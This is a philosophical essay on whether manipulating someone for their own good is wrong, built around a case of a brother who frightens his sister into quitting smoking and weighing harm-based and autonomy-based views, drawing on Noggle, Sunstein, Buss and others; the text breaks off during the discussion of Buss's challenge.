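# Is it wrong to manipulate someone for their own good?

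## What benevolent manipulation is and why it separates the theories

Benevolent manipulation, also called paternalistic manipulation, is manipulation meant to benefit the person being manipulated, whom philosophers call the target. People often mean well when they frighten relatives out of bad habits, steer patients toward an operation or soothe confused people with untruths. Benevolent manipulation interests moral philosophers because the most obvious thing wrong with manipulation is the harm it does. Here that harm is missing, so anyone who still objects has to explain what else is wrong with it.

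Suppose Ana smokes. She knows the risks and has decided to go on. Her brother Ben starts telling her stories about smokers, such as a man who lost his voice at forty and a mother who died a month before her daughter's wedding. The stories are all true, but Ben picks only the worst ones, and he knows he is making Ana far more afraid than the evidence justifies. Ana quits and is healthier for it, and she never finds out what Ben did.

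Whether Ben wronged her depends a good deal on what makes manipulation wrong in general. Philosophers disagree about that, and about what manipulation is.

### What counts as manipulation

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle sorts the proposed definitions into three rough families. In the first, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Few everyday tactics bypass reasoning so completely, so some philosophers in this family require only that the influence be hidden, meaning that the target doesn't understand how someone is influencing her. In the second, manipulation is trickery that leads the target into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a skewed pattern of attention, as Iago does to Othello. In the third, it is pressure that falls short of force, such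 as nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail.

Ben's storytelling is a fairly clear case of trickery. It is also partly hidden, since Ana hears the stories but doesn't know that Ben selected them. It involves no pressure. If Ben had refused to visit until she gave up cigarettes, he would have been pressuring her without hiding anything.

None of the families fits every case. Nagging is hardly hidden and needn't trick anybody, so definitions based on trickery miss it. If "getting around reason" includes any influence that isn't an argument, it covers dressing well for a job interview and graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which don't seem obviously manipulative. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works that way. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) reviews the leading definitions and comes to suspect that no definition will capture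 manipulation. A rough one is enough for judging Ben: manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that works by trickery, by pressure or by getting around the target's reasoning.

Persuasion would have meant giving Ana the mortality figures, or a fair sample of smokers that included those who died in old age of other causes, and letting her judge for herself. Coercion would have meant a threat so severe that nobody could reasonably expect her to resist it.

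Lying is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Stokke points out in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* that many stock examples of paternalism are lies. A doctor misleads a patient about her illness to spare her a depression, for example, or the police tell a widow that her husband died instantly when he didn't. Some philosophers count every lie as manipulation. Cohen doubts this, and imagines a grumpy man who says he has no clue where the market is so that a stranger will leave him alone. The man lies, but he hardly engages with the stranger's psychology. It is clearer that people can manipulate with truths. Cohen reports that people who ask to go first at the photocopier succeed much more often when they add "because I have to make some copies", which is true but gives no reason to let them go first.

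It matters that Ben's stories are true. Had he lied, someone could condemn him for the lie and never reach the question about manipulation.

A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word, is a change in how someone presents options that predictably shifts what people choose, without removing any option or making it much more expensive or difficult to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* lists the standard examples. A cafeteria puts the healthy food at eye level. An employer enrols everyone in the pension plan and lets them opt out. A road authority paints the lane lines closer together on a sharp bend, so that drivers think they are going faster than they are and slow down. Sunstein also counts reminders and satellite navigation as nudges, so many nudges are not plausibly manipulation. The painted lines are a harder case because they work by an illusion.

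Gerald Dworkin's analysis of paternalism, in the same entry, has three conditions: the paternalist interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and does so only because he believes it will benefit them. Ben plainly meets the last two. Ana can't have consented to something she knew nothing about. It is less clear whether he interferes with her autonomy, and Dworkin calls that condition the trickiest to pin down. Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference, along with withholding information that a person has a right to have. Ben withholds the stories that end well, but it would be odd to say that Ana had a right to hear them from her brother.

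### Degrees of wrongness

Calling manipulation wrong can mean several things. Manipulation is absolutely wrong if it is wrong whatever the consequences. Very few philosophers think it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject gives the usual reason, which is that it seems absurd to forbid an interrogator to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

A more moderate position is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, though stronger reasons may outweigh that reason. An act is wrong on balance if it is wrong once all the reasons are weighed. So the interrogator's trick may be pro tanto wrong and still be right on balance.

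Calling an act prima facie wrong is a weaker claim. It means that there is a presumption against the act, but the presumption can fail, and then nothing counts against the act. Feints in sport and tear-jerking scenes in the theatre are plausible examples. (W. D. Ross made "prima facie duty" famous but meant by it a real moral consideration, which is why *The Problem of Explanation and Reason-Giving Account of pro tanto Duties* recommends "pro tanto" as the less misleading label.) Marcia Baron holds that there is always a presumption against manipulation, that it sometimes fails altogether, and that when it holds, the manipulation is still only pro tanto wrong. Shlomo Cohen rejects even the presumption, arguing that people constantly manipulate one another to smooth over awkwardness and insecurity, and that social life would go badly without it.

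Comparing manipulation with an equally effective alternative can show whether it is pro tanto or only prima facie wrong. Suppose an hour with the plain figures would have got Ana to quit just as surely as Ben's stories. If Ben should have used the figures instead, and the only relevant difference is that they are not manipulative, then something counted against the stories, even if they would have been justified had nothing else worked. If it makes no moral difference which he picks, then the presumption against manipulation has failed and the stories were not wrong in any degree.

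### Whether a sincere benefactor can manipulate

On Noggle's influential account (1996), a slightly different Ben would not be a manipulator. *Manipulative Actions* describes three psychological levers that a manipulator can work: belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to the ones that bear on it. Desires should fit what she believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to things only as much as those things matter. To manipulate someone is to try to move her levers away from those settings.

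Noggle considers three standards for what counts as ideal, an objective one, the target's own and the influencer's, and picks the influencer's. One reason is the parallel with lying. Someone who asserts what he disbelieves has lied, even if it turns out to be true. The other reason is that it makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it, and on this definition they can.

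A drawback of this account is that it clears sincere people of manipulation. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail to produce the sadness he thinks their suffering deserves is not manipulating anyone. By the same reasoning, Ben does not manipulate Ana if he sincerely believes that terror is the fitting response to a cigarette and that smokers who die old are irrelevant. Noggle's account still allows the criticism that Ben is pushy or mistaken.

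Manipulation can be benevolent on this account, because its ideals concern beliefs, desires and emotions, not welfare. If Ben knows that the fear is out of proportion, he is pushing Ana's emotions away from where he thinks they belong, however much good he expects to come of it. Noggle describes one such case, "benevolent or paternalistic instrumental manipulation", in which someone puts a person into a bad state of mind to bring her to a good one. Noggle thinks this might sometimes be permissible, depending on how much the good state matters and how bad the first state is.

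Two examples from Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, help to place Ben. Dunstan argues that shocking pictures on cigarette packets are not manipulative, because they bring a risk to the front of smokers' minds, where it ought to be. But someone who tells a conspiracy-minded friend that nicotine is a government mind-control drug does manipulate him, even though the friend benefits from quitting. Ben falls between these cases. He presents real risks, as the packets do, but like the smoker's friend, he is trying to produce a state of mind that he knows the facts don't warrant.

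The problem with Noggle's account is that it doesn't count some people as manipulators when they seem to be manipulating others. Dunstan discusses a counterexample from Jason Hanna, in which a cult leader uses all the usual recruiting tactics and sincerely believes that they help recruits see the truth, yet surely manipulates them. Hanna would replace the influencer's own standard with an objective one. Dunstan would rather keep Noggle's standard and examine the tactics more closely. Love bombing, for instance, means showing recruits exaggerated affection. Nobody can knowingly do that without intending them to believe something false about how much the group cares for them, so the leader is sincere about the doctrine but not in his methods.

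This reply works for love bombing. It works less well for Ben, because frightening someone is not in itself insincere. If a terrified brother passes on only horror stories because he thinks nothing else is relevant, this view still doesn't count him as a manipulator. It is hard to believe that his sincerity makes so much difference to what happens to Ana.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects to the 1996 account that a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level is manipulating students without trying to give anyone a faulty belief or emotion. He wants the students to eat salad, and if they choose it for poor reasons, that is a side effect. Klenk proposes that manipulation is negligence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the target see what reasons she has. This objection has some force in the case of nudgers, who may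 never think about anyone's state of mind. (Cohen uses the same example against Noggle differently, arguing that a customer who grabs the salad in front of him on a short lunch break isn't choosing badly, so manipulation needn't make anyone fall short of an ideal.) Klenk's objection has no force in Ben's case, because Ben uses the excessive fear to get Ana to stop, so he can't call it a side effect.

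Cohen also objects that Noggle focuses on the state a person ends up in and pays too little attention to how she got there. In one of Cohen's examples, Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and gives it for that reason. He also knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks unenthusiastically to keep her from guessing that he plans to follow the advice himself. Rachel ends up believing something true for good reasons, but Cohen still judges that Michael has acted manipulatively. That seems right, and if it is, benevolent manipulation can occur without leaving anyone's beliefs or feelings distorted.

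What follows doesn't depend on settling this. If Ben knows that the fear is excessive, he manipulates Ana by Noggle's standard, Hanna's objective standard and Klenk's. Only Anne Barnhill's definition might exclude him, because it also requires that the influence typically, or in the circumstances, go against the target's self-interest. Dunstan rejects this requirement, and the nicotine lie shows why, since the friend is better off but someone has still made a fool of him.

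In any case, the addition wouldn't settle whether what Ben did was morally permissible, whatever the right word for it is.

### How the test works

Three explanations of why manipulation is wrong dominate the literature. The harm view is that manipulation is wrong only when and because it leaves the target worse off. The autonomy view is that it is wrong because it damages the target's capacity or opportunity to govern her own life. The respect view is that it is wrong because of how it treats the target, whatever it does to her welfare or autonomy. Other philosophers appeal to the mistakes manipulation causes, or to rights, character or relationships.

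In ordinary cases the three views agree. Suppose a salesman uses Ben's stories to frighten Ana into buying a useless herbal cure. He costs her money, distorts her decision, and treats her like a machine. Defenders of all three views can condemn him, each for a different reason, so the case doesn't help us choose between those reasons.

Keeping the tactic fixed and removing the other features of the case one at a time helps separate the theories. If Ben takes the salesman's place and uses the same stories and the same fear, the harm is gone, because Ana is healthier and never learns what he did. If the harm view is correct, Ben has done nothing wrong, not even pro tanto, though defenders of the other two views can still object. If Ana has also sincerely resolved to quit but is slipping, and the fear holds her to her own decision, then the loss of autonomy is arguably gone too, and only the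 respect view straightforwardly implies that Ben wrongs her. At each step, the question is whether it would have been morally better if the plain figures had worked instead. If the answer is still yes after a feature is removed, that feature can't be the whole explanation.

Other versions of the case change Ana herself. She might be fourteen and not yet entitled to make every decision for herself, or she might have dementia and be unable to remember the figures long enough to weigh them.

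Shelly Kagan calls arguments of this kind contrast arguments. They are controversial because they seem to assume that moral factors simply add up, an assumption that *The Significance of Value Additivity* examines. Often things don't add up this way. For example, a team of mediocre footballers who play well together can beat a team of brilliant loners. Harm might likewise matter more when combined with disrespect than it does alone. If Ben wrongs Ana without harming her, then harm is not necessary for the wrong, whether or not moral factors add up. But it wouldn't follow that harm counts for little in the salesman's case.

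People may also not really accept the stipulations. Even when told that quitting is good for Ana, they may still suspect that Ben can't know that, and disapprove for that reason rather than because of his method. It is better to raise that doubt explicitly in a separate case, where Ana is already dying of something else, cigarettes are one of her few remaining pleasures, and Ben, meaning well, frightens her into quitting.

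## The view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms

If Ana is already dying and Ben frightens her into giving up one of her last pleasures, he makes her life worse, which easily explains what he did wrong. In the original case he makes her life better, so the harm view implies that he does not wrong her.

### What the view has going for it

The harm view explains well why the worst manipulation is so bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions relationships in which manipulation leads to subordination and abuse, and tricks that draw people into exploitative contracts. A man who convinces his wife that she is losing her mind so that she signs over the house does something far worse than a friend who sulks until you agree to come to a party, and the obvious difference is how much harm each does.

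A defender of the view also doesn't need a theory of autonomy, which is an advantage because philosophers disagree about what autonomy is and whether tricks like Ben's reduce it. The psychologist Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, argues that most of us have a naive idea of how independent our decisions are. He cites an experiment in which a South African lender offered people loans by letter at randomly chosen interest rates. Among male clients, a picture of a smiling woman in the corner of the letter increased borrowing as much as cutting the monthly rate by 4.5 percentage points. Shafir doubts that we can say what a choice free of manipulation would look like. He concludes that well-meaning people should be more willing to manipulate for good ends, because otherwise they leave manipulation to people with worse intentions.

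The fact that such influences are everywhere doesn't make it permissible to use them on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to the jostling in a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door to make him late for a job interview. This is a good reply to the claim that whatever is unavoidable is permissible, but a weaker reply to the harm view, because Jones harms his rival. A closer parallel to Ben's case would be a passenger who shoves a daydreaming stranger out at the stop he was about to miss. That is rude, but not nearly as bad, which suggests that harm explains much of our reaction to Jones.

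Finally, the view allows kind influence, such as a compliment that calms a nervous host. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, imagines a benign manipulator who knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes. Welfarists, who think that only how well people's lives go matters, should celebrate such a person. Sunstein himself thinks that highly manipulative acts by benign and informed people are acceptable on grounds of welfare but objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity, so he isn't endorsing the harm view.

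In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen is also tolerant of kind manipulation, but for a different reason. He argues that manipulation as such is not pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. A well-meant trick can still be wrong on his view because it is deceptive, while the harm view would count it as wrong only if the deception left someone worse off.

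### The comparison

On this view, Ben harms Ana if manipulating her makes her life go worse overall than it would have gone otherwise, and the size of the harm is the difference. Suppose the needless fear and the lost enjoyment of smoking lower her welfare by 2 units, and the extra years of health raise it by 20. She is then 18 units better off. Because Ben hasn't harmed her, the view implies that he has done nothing wrong, not even a pro tanto wrong that the benefit outweighs.

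The numbers are made up, but writing the view this way shows that its defenders have to make two choices. One is whether to compare what actually happens or what Ben could reasonably expect. If a car kills Ana a month after she quits, she has spent her last month frightened and craving cigarettes, and Ben has made her life worse. It would be strange if the accident turned a harmless act into a wrong one, so it seems better to use expected welfare.

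The other choice is what "if he doesn't" means. Ben might have said nothing, in which case Ana would have gone on smoking, or he might have given her the plain figures. If the figures would have made her quit without giving her nightmares, then the stories leave her worse off than the figures would have, and a defender of the harm view can criticise Ben for choosing them. But this criticism is about the nightmares rather than the manipulation. Suppose the figures would have frightened her just as much. Then her welfare is the same either way, and the harm view implies that it makes no moral difference whether Ben informs his sister or plays on her fears, which is hard to believe.

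### Why showing that a nudge works doesn't settle the matter

Most people share this reaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that benevolent manipulation could never be even pro tanto wrong "strikes most people as implausible", and the simple harm view has few defenders, if any. This doesn't refute the view, because people may still be doubting that Ben knows what is good for Ana. But the encyclopedia also points out that nobody settles the debate about whether paternalistic nudges are wrongfully manipulative just by showing that they benefit people.

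One of Sunstein's examples helps explain why. Health officials warn people that their chance of dying from heart disease will triple unless they take some precaution. The chance is 1 in 100,000, so tripling it adds only 2 in 100,000, but "triple" sounds much more alarming. If 50 million people take the precaution because of the warning, the officials will have saved about 1,000 lives. Sunstein regards the warning as mildly manipulative and thinks that saving lives might justify it.

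If the harm view were true, critics of the warning could only dispute whether its benefits outweigh its harms. They might say that the precaution is more trouble than it is worth, since 49,999 out of every 50,000 people who take it would have been fine anyway. But a critic can accept that the warning is worth it for everyone, given the risk, and still object that the officials didn't tell people what the risk was. The 1,000 lives may be a good enough answer to that objection, but on the harm view it would not be an objection at all.

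American courts raised both sorts of objection to the frightening pictures that the Food and Drug Administration wanted on cigarette packets. As Sunstein reports, the appeals court rejected the requirement because the agency didn't have enough evidence to justify it. The lower court had complained that the pictures aimed to provoke people into quitting, which is different from informing them. Better evidence of success could satisfy the appeals court, but it would do nothing about the lower court's complaint. (The legal question was whether the government could force tobacco companies to print the pictures, so neither ruling shows that anyone wronged smokers.)

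### Harms that depend on Ana finding out

A defender of the harm view might reply that the comparison leaves out some of what Ana loses. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of suffering. Desire theorists think it is getting what you want. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

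For a hedonist, the most plausible harms of manipulation are distress and lost trust. People often feel used when they learn they were manipulated, and Sunstein notes that a welfarist has to count that feeling. He adds that hidden manipulation is risky because it may be discovered. Ana might also stop relying on Ben, and both would lose something.

If Ana never discovers the manipulation, she feels no distress and trusts Ben as much as ever. Her life may well feel better too. *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013), also by Sunstein, cites evidence that cigarette taxes make smokers happier, apparently because they smoke less or quit. So a hedonist who accepts the harm view has to conclude that Ben did nothing wrong in this case.

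The hedonist could appeal to the risk of discovery instead. If there was a one in ten chance that Ana would find out, the hedonist would count a tenth of the distress she would have felt. But a small risk of distress won't outweigh years of health. The argument also has the odd implication that Ben should hide how he chose the stories, because the better he deceives Ana about it, the less wrong he does.

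There is a deeper problem with explaining the wrong by the distress. Thomas Nagel argued in his essay "Death" that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, and not the other way round. If Ana would be upset because she'd think Ben had wronged her, her being upset can't be what makes it true that he did. (How much people really resent being manipulated for their own good is a separate, empirical question.)

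### Harms she would never notice

Desire theorists can more easily argue that the manipulation harms Ana, because a desire can go unsatisfied without anyone noticing. If Ana wants her brother to be straightforward with her and he isn't, she doesn't get what she wants, however content she feels. Sissela Bok, quoted by Stokke, makes the related point that people who discover an important lie see that it left them "unable to act as they would have wanted". If Ana had known how Ben was choosing his stories, she would presumably have discounted them and kept smoking.

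This harm occurs even if Ana never discovers the manipulation. However, it depends on Ana wanting not to be manipulated, and some people want the opposite. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation. This view also treats manipulation like anything else Ana would rather Ben didn't do. If she hates lectures even more than tricks, the plain figures would harm her more than the stories.

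A desire theorist may doubt that Ben benefits Ana, who knew the risks and wanted to go on smoking. If she wanted that most for her own life, getting her to quit might leave her worse off, and the case would no longer separate the harm view from its rivals. But people's wants conflict. Lichtenberg, in *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good*, gives the example of people who want to be fit and also like ice cream. For the case to test the harm view, we have to suppose that Ana also wants things that smoking would have prevented, such as seeing her children grow up, and that on the whole she gets more of what she wants by quitting.

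An objective-list theorist can say that Ana loses an achievement. Deciding to quit smoking after thinking it over is something to be proud of, but there is less to be proud of if your brother engineered the decision. Jeremy Waldron, whom Sunstein quotes, worries about what happens to "the self-respect we invest in our own willed actions" when others manipulate our choices for our own good. Ana keeps her self-respect because she thinks the decision was her own. But if achievement is good for people in itself, she has less of that good than she believes.

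But even if Ana has achieved less than she believes, she hasn't achieved less than she would have if Ben had said nothing, because she would still be smoking. She loses an achievement only by comparison with a life in which she quits because of the figures, or on her own. Fear may have pushed her to quit, but she still had to get through the cravings herself.

Dignity is a better candidate, because Ben's method affects it even if nothing else would have worked. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), Sunstein writes that we might see dignity either as part of welfare or as an independent value. If it is part of welfare, disrespect is itself a harm, so every manipulator who offends against his target's dignity harms her, whether or not she finds out. This saves the harm view mostly by relying on the respect view, because the disrespect explains why there is any harm.

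Even then, the borrowing isn't enough to show that Ben wronged Ana. Suppose we subtract 5 units for her loss of dignity. M is still 13 units higher than N, so she is better off overall, and on the simple harm view Ben did nothing wrong. The same is true of the frustrated desire. To get even a pro tanto wrong, defenders of the view have to widen what counts as harm and also count each loss against Ben separately, instead of asking only whether Ana is better off overall. That amendment is sensible, and we think the same way about surgeons, who have a reason to avoid causing pain even when the operation is worth it. But defenders who adopt it give up the claim that manipulation is wrong only when it leaves the target worse off.

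### A general ban

Rule consequentialism is another way to defend the importance of harm. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Perhaps a rule against manipulation is one of these, even though some acts that break it are harmless.

There is a decent case for such a rule. Manipulators are often selfish, and even kind ones may know too little about what is good for someone else. Their targets often don't know they are being manipulated, so they are unlikely to correct them. If Ben had hidden Ana's cigarettes, she could have told him to give them back. Edward Glaeser makes a similar point about governments in a Cato Institute article. He argues that taxes and bans are easy to monitor, but softer methods that rely on persuasion and stigma are not, and governments have strong incentives to abuse them.

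In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, Jonathan Baron (2016) thinks manipulation is bad because its purpose is to prevent good reflection, or the choice that good reflection would lead to. He uses "good reflection" to mean open-minded thinking that serves the person's own goals. If reflection usually serves people's goals, a rule that protects it will usually leave them better off, even if Ana is an exception.

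If the rule against manipulation made an exception for cases where it benefits the target, nearly every manipulator with a conscience would think the exception applied to him. Whether a flat ban does better than a rule with exceptions is partly an empirical question. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, Sunstein describes two imaginary worlds. In Millville, people do best under a flat ban on government attempts to influence their choices. In Benthamville, they do better if the government can be paternalistic where individuals are likely to make mistakes and officials are not. Sunstein thinks a flat ban is very hard to defend in the United States, partly because governments can't avoid influencing choices. For instance, any form they design must have some layout, which can affect what people choose.

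That reason doesn't apply to Ben. Nobody has to tell Ana horror stories, so a ban on manipulation is easier to obey than a ban on influence. When the figures and the stories would work equally well, the ban on manipulation permits only the figures. Rule consequentialists can therefore explain why it would be wrong to use the stories in that case, which the simple harm view can't.

They have trouble explaining why Ana in particular should have a complaint. Someone who drives through a red light at an empty crossroads breaks a very good rule but doesn't wrong anybody. If Ben's only offence is breaking a useful rule, his treatment of Ana looks rather similar. The people who stand to lose are those whom other manipulators would harm if people stopped following the rule. But if Ana found out, she would object to what Ben did to her, not to his weakening a valuable social practice.

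The best reply is that rules justified by their benefits can give people rights. In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), Sunstein argues that both welfarists and Kantians should be prepared to endorse a moral right not to be manipulated. On a consequentialist account, property rights are justified because they benefit people in general. But if a neighbour secretly borrows your car and returns it with a full tank, you can still complain that he took it. Ana could likewise complain that Ben violated her right.

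This makes the complaint hers, but its basis is still odd. A rule consequentialist has to explain her right by how things would go for people in general if manipulation were allowed. Ana would probably think the explanation had more to do with what Ben did to her.

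## The view that manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy

According to the autonomy view, the most popular explanation, manipulation is wrong because it interferes with how people run their own lives. Ana had decided to keep smoking, and that decision was hers to make. Ben changed her mind by tampering with how she decided. If the autonomy view is right, Ben may have wronged Ana even though he made her healthier.

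Whether he did depends on what autonomy is. Philosophers agree that it means self-government, but on little else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), they accept that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but can't agree why. Ben's stories are much milder than brainwashing, so the answer in his case depends on which conception of autonomy we use.

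### Four conceptions of autonomy

One idea is that people govern themselves when their choices respond to the reasons they have. To see whether Ana's did, imagine that cigarettes were only a tenth as dangerous. The plain figures would then have been much less alarming, and she would probably have kept smoking. But Ben could still have found a man who lost his voice at forty, and Ana would have been just as afraid. So her decision to quit doesn't depend on how dangerous smoking is. Ben has damaged her autonomy in this choice, even if quitting is exactly what she had most reason to do. (Philosophers who take this approach usually ask only for sensitivity to a wide enough range of reasons. Ana might well start smoking again if she learned how Ben had picked the stories, so she hasn't lost the ability to respond to reasons in general.)

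Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin look instead at whether people endorse their own motives on reflection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives the example of a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but wishes he didn't want them. If he can't change his habits, he isn't autonomous with respect to smoking. Ana, by contrast, had thought about smoking and decided to carry on. Once Ben's stories have worked, she wants to quit and approves of wanting to. On Frankfurt's version, it doesn't matter where these attitudes came from, so Ana's quitting is as much her own as her smoking was, and Ben has changed her mind without damaging her autonomy.

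This is hard to believe in extreme cases. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, ask you to imagine that you love dogs and that your wife, a neuroscientist, secretly implants just the desires you need to wholeheartedly give your schnauzer to the pound. They expect Frankfurt to say you chose freely. But they think that if you found out, you should be baffled about whether the choice was yours.

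Dworkin's version is better here. As Taylor (2024) explains in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Dworkin required in 1976 that a person's motives not come from manipulation, deception or the withholding of relevant information. Ana's desire to quit fails this requirement because Ben manipulated her. But the requirement only lists manipulation among the things that destroy autonomy, so it can't explain why manipulation destroys it. John Christman's test is more informative. Roughly, a desire is your own if you wouldn't have resisted its development had you paid attention to how it was developing. Ana's desire probably fails this test, because she would have discounted the stories if she had noticed how Ben chose them.

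On another conception, autonomy includes being able to achieve the ends you have chosen. This is close to the desire theory of welfare, so it is almost as favorable to Ben as the harm view is. He thwarts Ana's choice to keep smoking but helps her reach ends she cares about more.

Small differences in wording also matter. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, defines personal autonomy as determining one's conduct by one's most cherished values, and rational autonomy as acting on what one *believes* to be the weightiest reasons. Ana believes she has overwhelming reason to quit, and she quits, so she is rationally autonomous by Darwall's definition. She is not autonomous by the test of whether her choice tracks the actual danger.

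Finally, we can consider autonomy over a whole life instead of in a single choice. For Joseph Raz, an autonomous person is part author of their own life. This requires certain mental abilities, enough worthwhile options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, also looks at people's life plans, and allows that someone who is sincerely self-critical can be autonomous despite many mistakes and lapses. By this standard, Ben's trick is one short episode. It counts against Ana's independence, but it may also give her ten more years of running her own life, without an addiction. The verdict would be very different if Ben also used such tricks to choose her job, her friends and her husband, because he would then be the main author of her life, even if it was long and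 healthy.

### The case for the view

The best argument for the autonomy view comes from consent. In one of Taylor's examples, a patient with high blood pressure tells his doctor that he won't take anything with sexual side effects. The doctor thinks treatment is critical, so she lies about the side effects of the drug she prescribes, and he takes it. Even if the drug saves his life and he escapes the side effects, he hasn't validly consented to taking it. This is hard to explain by harm, since he may not have suffered any. But it makes sense if consent is a way of controlling your own life, and the doctor has taken that control away from him.

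Bioethicists have built concern for autonomy into their standards. White (2017), in *How Autonomy Can Legitimate Beneficial Coercion*, describes an influential account on which people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with enough understanding and enough freedom from controlling influences. A deceived patient acts intentionally but does not meet the other two conditions.

The same explanation seems to fit Ana, whose brother steered a decision that was hers to make. It shows why she herself has a complaint, whether or not she ever finds out, which defenders of the harm view had trouble explaining.

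Taylor, however, argues that false beliefs can undermine consent but don't in themselves damage autonomy. His example is Seamus, a Scot who has learned from cartoons that raccoons are three to five inches long. When Seamus sees some ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Taylor says that whether Seamus directed his own action can't depend on facts about raccoons. This seems a bit hasty, because Seamus meant to report monsters and didn't, and doing what you mean to do is plausibly part of self-government. But if Taylor is right, invalid consent isn't always a sign that someone's autonomy has suffered.

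Even so, Taylor thinks that the lying doctor damages her patient's autonomy, because she arranged his beliefs to get the decision she wanted. A doctor who sincerely gave the same false information would not be directing him. Apparently, a doctor who passed on an incomplete list of side effects and didn't care whether he took the drug would not be directing him either. So the patient's autonomy depends partly on what the doctor believes and intends.

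That would help with an awkward variation on Ben's case. Suppose Ana had happened to hear the same stories on the radio, with nobody selecting them to frighten her. Her fear and her decision would have been the same. Taylor can say that her autonomy suffers only when Ben is behind the stories. Other defenders of the view can say that it suffers equally in both cases but that only Ben is responsible for the damage. On either answer, Ana can complain about Ben but not about the radio.

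The view protects people less if its defenders set the standard for autonomy too high. White imagines an injured marathon runner who wants an experimental operation with a 10% chance of repairing his leg and a 50% chance of putting him in a wheelchair. Running may matter so much to him that this is a sensible gamble. But someone assessing him might find the choice incomprehensible, conclude that he can't really understand it, and override him without admitting to any paternalism. A high standard makes it easier to find fault with the choice Ben produced, but it could also help him dismiss the choice he replaced. If only calm, well-informed choices by people free of cravings count as autonomous, he can say that Ana's smoking never was autonomous, so he had no autonomy to damage.

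### Promoting autonomy and honouring it

Defenders of the view also have to decide what the importance of autonomy requires of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation imagines a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course. The course opens up careers for her and makes her better at critical reflection, so in the long run she is more autonomous than she would have been. Suppose the trick costs her 1 unit of autonomy and the course gives her 5. (Nobody can really measure this, but the numbers help to keep two ideas apart.)

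If autonomy is a value to be promoted, we have reason to bring about as much of it as we can. The student's gain exceeds the loss by 4 units, so the teacher should use the trick unless she has a better option. If autonomy is a constraint, we have reason not to damage people's autonomy ourselves, even when doing so would leave them with more autonomy overall. The student's later gains don't cancel that reason, so the constraint forbids the trick. Philip Pettit calls these two attitudes to a value promoting it and honouring it.

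Someone who wants to promote autonomy can still care about methods. If honest advice would have been just as sure to get the student onto the course, the teacher should have given it, because the student's total autonomy would then have been 5 rather than 4. Someone who treats autonomy as a constraint needn't think the constraint is absolute. They might permit manipulation when a bomb is about to go off, but not merely because it would increase the target's total autonomy.

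The encyclopedia describes a compromise in which the temporary loss of autonomy makes the manipulation pro tanto wrong, but the overall gain keeps it from being wrong on balance. The same could be said of manipulation that keeps someone to a resolution she has made for herself. This is more plausible than just adding up gains and losses, because it leaves us something to regret. But it still treats autonomy as something to promote, since it allows a gain in the target's own autonomy to make up for a loss. People who think autonomy is a constraint will reject it for that reason.

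Both sides have a point. Enoch holds that, other things being equal, a life is better for being autonomous. If so, it would be odd if we had no reason to promote autonomy. But Barilan points out that most ethical theories, except act utilitarianism, make the duty not to interfere with people much stronger than the duty to help them. Ben clouds Ana's judgement, whereas another brother might notice that she has become equally muddled on her own and not bother to correct her. If autonomy is only something to promote, both brothers have the same kind of reason to act otherwise, and it is equally strong. Most people would think Ben is more to blame, which is easier to explain if there is a constraint against damaging autonomy ourselves.

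A constraint against damaging autonomy applies only when someone damages autonomy. If autonomy belongs only to a life taken as a whole, and Ben has made Ana's whole life more autonomous, the constraint doesn't forbid what he did. To condemn him, a defender of the view has to say both that manipulation can damage autonomy in a single choice and that later gains don't excuse the person who does the damage.

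### Buss's challenge

Sarah Buss's 2005 paper *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* argues that this approach is mistaken. Buss writes that our obligation not to manipulate or deceive one another "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Part of the argument is that people who are manipulated still make their own choices. Ben relied on Ana to decide for herself, and she did. He didn't take the cigarettes out of her hand. Martin and Strudler restate the reasoning as it applies to deception. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in the circumstances. Deception doesn't stop her from doing that, so if deception is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason. Columbus sailed west partly because he believed he might reach India, and nobody thinks his mistake made the decision any less his.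 If an honest mistake doesn't damage autonomy, it isn't obvious why a mistake caused by somebody else should.

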